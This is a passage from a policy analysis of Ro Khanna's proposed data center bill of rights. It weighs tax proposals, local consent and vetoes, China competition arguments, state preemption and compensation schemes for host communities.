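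Clawbacks often go unused because the targets are so low that a company would miss them only in a disaster. El Paso's incentives for the first phase, for example, are worth about $110 million, or $2.2 million for each of the 50 jobs. Columbia Law School warns that small towns may also lack the staff to check a company's payroll or the money to sue it. Officials may hesitate to penalize their largest taxpayer, especially if it might respond by cutting more jobs. Many data center agreements are also so new that nobody has had a chance to enforce their targets.

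### What is a fair share?

Khanna does not define a "fair share" of taxes. Suppose a data center buys $1 billion of equipment in a state with a 6% sales tax, takes in $300 million a year and costs local government $2 million a year in roads and emergency services. At least three definitions are possible:

- If a fair share means the same tax as other businesses pay, the company owes $60 million in sales tax where business equipment is generally taxable, but nothing where factories' machines are exempt.
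- If it means covering the costs the data center causes, the company owes $20 million over ten years.
- If it means a share of what the company earns, a 3% tax on its receipts would come to $90 million over ten years.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, favors something close to the last definition. He would normally become the committee's chair in January. His plan, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), came out on August 6, the day Khanna announced his resolution. It would tax data center operators' gross receipts (revenue before expenses) at a "low single-digit rate". Small company IT departments and small local operators would be exempt, unless the operators sold their services to a hyperscale company.

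A company that runs AI models in its own data center may have no separate receipts to tax. For the largest operators and customers, Wyden would therefore calculate a minimum taxable amount from the data center's costs plus a typical profit. Equipment from before 2024 would reduce the tax for all but the biggest companies.

Wyden would also end three federal tax breaks for new data centers. One lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several years. At the 21% corporate rate, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of equipment can cut that year's tax by $210 million, though it has smaller deductions later. The second benefits investors in low-income areas, and the third benefits real estate companies that rent out data centers.

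The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, proposed by Representative Andrea Salinas, also an Oregon Democrat, would instead tax data centers' electricity. Leddy found in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that experts across the political spectrum stressed neutrality, the principle that taxes should not favor or penalize particular kinds of investment. A special tax on data centers would be hard to reconcile with that principle, but ending their special tax breaks would be consistent with it.

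Khanna's tenth right concerns state and local taxes, so Wyden's tax would not carry it out. The money would go to the federal government, and Wyden's priority is to help people harmed by AI's effects on the economy, so a town beside a data center might receive none of it.

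## The case for and against community consent

Khanna has never set out his reasoning step by step, but his speeches and the resolution's "whereas" clauses amount to this argument:

1. A data center's neighbors bear much of its cost.
2. Most of the gains go to people elsewhere.
3. People who bear the costs of a project should be able to refuse it.
4. States and developers have not let them refuse.
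5. Congress should therefore secure a community's power to refuse.

Cole reported that Khanna told his Philadelphia audience, "The community should have the ability to say no." Most objections to his resolution are to that principle, but the other steps have problems too.

### Do neighbors bear the costs?

Britschgi (2026) argues in *Live Free or Ban Data Centers*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, that data centers are fairly harmless neighbors because they give off no noxious fumes, are not especially noisy, and have small staffs that put little strain on roads and schools. That is true of many data centers on an ordinary day, but not of the ones with gas turbines in Memphis or the ones in northern Virginia whose constant hum kept people awake.

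Neighbors can also find it hard to prove what a data center has done to them. Jeff and Beverly Morris live outside Mansfield, Georgia, less than 400 yards from a Meta data center. They blame its construction for brown well water that has ruined their appliances, according to The New Republic's *They Retired Here for a Country Idyll. But Meta Had Other Plans*. Khanna visited them and wrote to Meta demanding answers. Meta has denied harming the well, citing a groundwater study it commissioned. In August 2026, the couple and other residents sued Meta, developers and local authorities.

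If the Morrises are right that a data center damaged their well water, they will have lived with bad water for years before a court rules in their favor. That is a good reason to let people object before construction rather than sue afterward. But one disputed well does not show how often data centers damage their neighbors' water.

The argument for community consent is weaker for electricity costs, because customers whose own town refused a data center also pay them. A local power to reject data centers therefore protects residents better from noise and exhaust than from higher bills.

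### Do the gains go elsewhere?

In an essay for Fox News, Khanna wrote that the companies in and around his district make up nearly a third of the value of the US stock market. People all over the country own those shares, many through pension funds, but a town does not get a larger part of that wealth by hosting a data center.

The industry's own figures support the second step. In 2025 the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade association, published a study by the accounting firm PwC that credited the industry with 4.7 million American jobs. About 600,000 of those jobs were in data centers, and the rest were at suppliers and other businesses, often far from any data center. The coalition uses such figures to argue for data centers in general. The study came out more than a year before Khanna's resolution, and the coalition does not appear to have responded to the resolution.

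North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions, also supports data centers in general because they employ its members. In January 2026, Microsoft announced a partnership with the alliance to train workers for such projects. The alliance does not appear to have taken a position on Khanna's resolution either. Unions have more to lose from widespread refusals than most host towns do, because an electrician can move from one data center to the next for a whole career, while a town gets the construction work only once. They might still like the resolution's demands for job training and labor standards.

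Tax revenue is the main local gain, and it can be large. Loudoun County, Virginia, projects $1.3 billion from data centers, but Saxena reported that the money has not won residents over. Reason reported that the county's board has paused new approvals even though data center revenue has lowered tax rates and paid for schools. So the second step does not hold everywhere, and people may still want to refuse where it fails.

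Others object that a town can refuse a data center and still use AI that runs on computers in another town. A Washington Examiner opinion article makes this complaint in its title, *States shouldn’t reap AI benefits without bearing costs*. But people also use steel and gasoline without living beside a mill or refinery, and they pay for them. If a host town could set a price for accepting a data center, AI companies would pass some of that cost on to customers, including those in the towns that refused.

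### Should the people who bear the costs be able to refuse?

The third step doesn't distinguish a data center's neighbors from the wider community. Only a few hundred people in a county of 50,000 may hear the fans, but Khanna would give the community the power to reject the data center. The other residents could outvote the neighbors and approve it for the tax revenue. They could also reject one that the nearest families would have accepted for enough money.

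When a community refuses a data center, the landowner also loses something. Townhall's opinion article *Data Centers Aren’t the Problem. Scarcity Politics Is* (2026) argues that blanket moratoriums threaten property rights, and that governments should set environmental limits at the property line and let owners decide how to meet them. Such limits would deal with much of the noise but would not help people who object to losing farmland. They also depend on officials who enforce them, and Memphis had no such officials when the turbines arrived.

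Britschgi warned that zoning can stop "almost everything" as well as data centers. Some rural counties in southeastern Ohio have no zoning, and data center proposals have led residents there to consider adopting it. One woman was glad she could put up a fence without permission, but still wanted some protection from data centers. A power limited to data centers, like the one Khanna proposes, would suit her better than a full zoning code.

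### Housing, wind and solar

The principle that people burdened by a project may refuse it would let residents keep out not only data centers but also apartments, homeless shelters and wind farms. States have spent years taking that power away. Engadget called Khanna's resolution "the inverse" of the laws in his own state, California, that limit local objections to dense housing.

Blocking housing hurts different people than blocking a data center does. A suburb that blocks apartments raises rents for people who work nearby and want to live there but cannot vote in its elections. If the suburb blocks a data center, customers can usually get the same service from one 500 miles away. Some services need computers close to their users, but training an AI model does not.

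A power line needs permission all along its route, whereas a data center needs only one willing county. Suppose a line crosses ten counties, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is 35%. Now suppose a data center developer can choose among ten counties, each with only a 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 65%. Giving every county a veto can therefore block a power line that nearly every county would accept, and still often allow a data center that most would reject.

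This advantage would shrink if opinion turned against data centers everywhere at once, because the ten decisions would no longer be independent. It would also shrink if Congress gave a veto to every town that a data center affects.

Solar farms are the hardest comparison for Khanna to answer. Like data centers, they can be built in many places, and their neighbors make some of the same complaints about farmland and scenery. Illinois and Michigan both limited local bans on wind and solar farms in 2023. New York lets a state office set aside local rules that it finds unreasonably burdensome. Ohio, by contrast, let counties ban large wind and solar projects in 2021.

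Someone who wants a local veto over data centers but not over solar farms therefore needs a reason other than location. The usual one is that solar power reduces climate damage, which harms everyone, while the benefits of more AI are in dispute. That is a judgment about what the country needs, and people who think it needs AI just as badly will reject it. Solar farms also matter to Khanna for a practical reason, since he wants every data center to use clean energy and some community has to host the panels.

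Congress has already tried a compromise for cell phone towers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Reason cites as a precedent for federal action on data centers, lets local governments decide where towers go, but they cannot shut out wireless service altogether. They must decide within a reasonable time and put any refusal in writing, supported by substantial evidence. A similar law for data centers would leave towns a say but not let them refuse without reasons. It would be harder to justify, though, because a data center, unlike a cell tower, does not need to be near the people who use it.

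### Would refusals help China?

In a post on August 31, 2026, President Trump called data centers the "Golden Goose" and wrote that communities that turn them away will "end up being backwards and poor". His administration also says the country needs data centers to stay ahead of China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, made the same argument against Bernie Sanders's proposed national moratorium. "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China," he wrote, according to Daly. Fetterman wrote this more than four months before Khanna's resolution, and Trump's post was about local refusals in general.

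A town's refusal helps China only if it reduces or delays data center construction in the United States, and often it just moves the data center elsewhere. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that bans in a few states would not slow AI, because a data center in Texas serves as well as one in New York. But Texas has since paused permits too. The article warns that the country could lose its main source of economic growth if almost all states blocked data centers. It also says that limits on the resources that go into AI would be good in the long run, so the warning does not come from someone who wants as many data centers as possible.

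Local refusals are more likely to delay data centers than to prevent them. Suppose local governments refuse 30 of every 100 planned data centers of equal size, and developers build 24 of them elsewhere a year later. The country would permanently lose 6% of the planned capacity and get another 24% a year late. In a close race, the delay could matter more than the loss. Nobody seems to have seriously estimated the real numbers.

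Khanna has not answered this objection directly. On NBC in August, Kristen Welker asked him whether the United States could keep its lead in AI if it opposed data centers. He replied that "you can't shove a data center down the throats of a local community" without giving it a say, and that even technology leaders saw the need for a pause, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Ro Khanna calls for 'Data Center Bill of Rights'*. He was arguing for fairness to communities and did not address whether their refusals would make the country lose its lead.

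In September, Khanna questioned whether the AI race with China is worth winning. In an interview published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he compared winning an AI war to winning a nuclear war and called for an agreement with China that each side could verify. Such an agreement would make a slower American buildout less risky. Without one, Khanna is asking people who worry about China to accept some delay for the sake of local consent.

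The argument about China shows only that the United States needs enough data centers, not that Conshohocken has to host one. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican who promotes data centers as a way to compete with China, seems to agree. He told voters in late July, before Khanna introduced the resolution, that developers should commit in advance to protect energy costs and water, hire local workers, invest in the community and pay taxes. The community can then decide, he said. "And if they choose not to, that's their choice," The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted him as saying.

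McCormick and Khanna therefore agree on the third step, at least in principle, but neither has explained what should happen if nearly every community says no.

### Which places would end up with the data centers?

The power to refuse a data center is worth more to a town with the money to use it. Liu (2026) argued in the Salon article *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con* that underfunded local governments are no match for developers. Hill County, Texas, gave up its moratorium eight days after a developer sued. A rich suburb could have hired specialists to defend the suit, and it would also have needed the tax revenue from data centers less.

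If this pattern is general, Khanna's second right would shift data centers from places with lawyers to places without them. TechRadar, one of the few outlets to criticize the resolution itself, raised a related concern that it would move the problem to rural areas. No study appears to have compared incomes in places that refuse data centers and places that accept them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

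There are also clear exceptions, such as Prince George's County, Maryland, which has money troubles. A developer wanted to build a $5 billion data center campus on the site of the county's abandoned Landover Mall. A resident struggling to pay her rent started a petition against it and collected more than 25,000 signatures. The county executive suspended permits in 2025, and the council later adopted a two-year moratorium, according to *The AI industry’s biggest mistake is treating voters like idiots* (Meyrat, 2026). The residents weren't rich, but they were organized enough to stop the project. However, the mall site is still empty, and losing the project hurts a poor county more than it would a wealthy one.

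Under the present system, data centers already go to places that cannot resist them, such as Boxtown, the Memphis neighborhood near xAI's turbines. Congress could make Khanna's version fairer by setting limits on noise and pollution that apply everywhere, as the resolution's sixth right calls for, so that a town short of money could not trade away its residents' health. Free technical advice for local governments would also help.

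Some of the projects may move abroad. Ramachandran and Sabhikhi (2026) note in *No Data Centers in Anyone's Backyard* that Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates are courting data centers, and that opponents there often have fewer ways to object. In Andhra Pradesh, India, promoters of a $15 billion Google project promised 188,000 jobs, but journalists and residents who checked the claim came up with 1,225. The government refused a request to see its agreement with the companies. People who worry about China would rather have a data center in India than in China, but would prefer Ohio to either. A data center in India may also be worse for its neighbors than one in China or Ohio.

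### Have states and developers overruled communities?

Tucson's residents learned who was behind the Project Blue data center only after the county had sold the land. West Virginia canceled local zoning for large data centers, and other states have tried to limit local control. At least nine considered a total of 12 bills within two years to curb local power over data centers and AI, according to the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes such laws (Truthout, *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*). In New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, the bills would create a "right to compute". The center says their sponsors copied a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state lawmakers.

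However, legislatures consider many bills that never pass, and Reason doubts that state preemption will rescue data centers. It contrasts them with housing, where advocates moved decisions to the state because state lawmakers favored growth more than town councils did. Governors who once welcomed data centers are now restricting them too, so a developer who appeals from the town to the state may find no more support there.

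Reason wants more data centers and Khanna wants communities to be able to stop them, but if the magazine is right about the politics, the danger his third right addresses is already shrinking. The fourth step described West Virginia fairly well in 2025, but it doesn't fit New York or Oregon in late 2026. Khanna could answer that a right matters most when the politics change, and that state leaders who now oppose data centers may change their minds once a few budgets run short.

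### Should Congress secure the power?

Even if the first four steps hold, Congress may not be the right body to act. In *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform*, LeRoy (2026), a former director of Good Jobs First, makes the case for the states and calls public engagement the key to every other reform. States already write the rules for local zoning and subsidies, so they can require full disclosure of a project before any vote without raising the constitutional questions that a federal law would. But the states most eager for data centers are the least likely to adopt this approach.

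The federal government may also be the greater threat to local control. Federal law already allows gas pipelines to be built over local objections, and it can do the same for some long-distance power lines. The law firm Bracewell (2026) cites these as precedents for a federal law against local data center bans. One of its lawyers, Scott Segal, predicted that the country will build data centers regardless, because "it's too important". An AT&T executive has suggested federal permitting rules that would replace conflicting state requirements, partly so developers would know what to file and when to expect a decision.

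The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* proposes that Congress keep permits under state and local control and make clear that the president cannot use emergency powers to set aside zoning laws. The proposal covers data centers generally and does not mention Khanna's resolution. It would stop the federal government from overruling a county but would still let the county's own state do so, which is the reverse of Khanna's third right.

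Supporters of local control also take a political risk when they ask Congress to decide who controls data center sites. Once lawmakers of both parties treat the question as a federal one, a later majority that favors the industry could pass a law taking that control away from communities.

### Is local consent too weak?

Supporters of a national moratorium accept most of Khanna's complaints but think his remedy is too small. They argue that if one town refuses a data center, the same AI model can be trained in a town that accepts one. If that model puts people out of work or proves dangerous, the consent of the data center's neighbors does not reduce the harm.

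In 2025, the environmental group Food & Water Watch became the first national organization to call for a halt to new AI data centers. That December, more than 230 environmental groups signed a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium. When Sanders introduced his moratorium bill in March 2026, Food & Water Watch urged Congress to "move quickly to sponsor, champion, and pass" it, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide*. All these statements predate Khanna's resolution, so they aren't evidence of what the groups think of his list. None of the major groups appears to have endorsed or opposed it.

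Local refusals may attract so much support because people have few other ways to say no to AI companies. Talking Points Memo's *It's the AI Economy … We're Just Living In It* calls these refusals "the one case where democratic self-government" can say no. But a town council is a poor place to settle what AI should be allowed to do, since it can only decide where one building goes.

On CNN's *State of the Union* (2026), Khanna used the example of a brownfield, an abandoned industrial site, to defend leaving the choice to states and communities. If a data center there did not raise electricity prices or use up local water, and the company paid for schools and lasting jobs, he thought communities and states should be free to accept it, which they could not do under a national moratorium.

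He has separate proposals for the wider harms. In the same interview, he called for a tax on the use of AI and robots, to encourage companies to hire people, and for a federal program to employ young workers. So the objection counts against presenting local consent as an answer to AI's effects on jobs or safety, but not against supporting it as one policy among several.

The two approaches may still compete. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) describes them as seemingly competing visions from two possible presidential candidates, Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez. If towns negotiate good terms and residents stop protesting, the movement for national rules on AI could lose some of its most active supporters.

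### Paying communities to agree

Disputes over national needs and local costs are easier to resolve if a community that accepts a data center ends up better off than one that refuses. Newman (2026), in *Vilifying Data Centers is Silly*, favors this approach and suggests that local leaders use their leverage to cut homeowners' property taxes and secure funding for clean energy.

How the money is divided matters as much as the amount. Suppose a data center lowers the value of the 40 nearest homes by $60,000 each, a total of $2.4 million, and the developer offers the town's 4,000 households $4 million. If every household gets $1,000, the proposal could pass by a large majority while 40 families lose $59,000 each. If the developer first compensates those families for their losses, $1.6 million remains, or $400 for every household. The town still gains, and the 40 families no longer subsidize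 everyone else. This also addresses a gap in Khanna's argument between the neighbors who bear the costs and the community that gives consent.

Paying a community does not always win its consent. In 1993, economists asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their town, and 51% said yes. When they added a yearly payment to the offer, support fell to 25%. Apparently, people who would have accepted the site as a civic duty disliked being paid for it, or took the payment as a sign of danger. The effect may be weaker for data centers, which are less frightening than nuclear waste and which few people feel a duty to host. But Loudoun's residents have not become fonder of data centers as the revenue has grown.

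Finland had more success with a veto. Its law lets a municipality refuse a nuclear facility, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent store for spent nuclear fuel. Eurajoki already had reactors and depended on them for tax revenue, which made agreement easier. Still, the case shows that a community with the power to refuse may accept a facility far less popular than a data center.

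If data centers are as important to national security as Trump and Fetterman believe, the federal government could add to what developers offer communities. A yearly federal payment for each megawatt would spread the cost over the taxpayers who are supposed to benefit. It would also test how much the country values the extra capacity, because Congress would have to vote for the money.

Local governments can also make agreement easier by choosing sites before a developer arrives. Craig Johnson, the mayor of Elk Grove Village, Illinois, proposed setting aside several hundred acres for a technology park, on land with no homes nearby that already had industrial zoning, electricity and water. Residents can debate such a park once, in public, without facing a company's deadline. At the conference Saxena covered, Lance Alvarez of the developer NTT Global Data Centers said the model works for smaller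 data centers but offers little to campuses that need a gigawatt of electricity.
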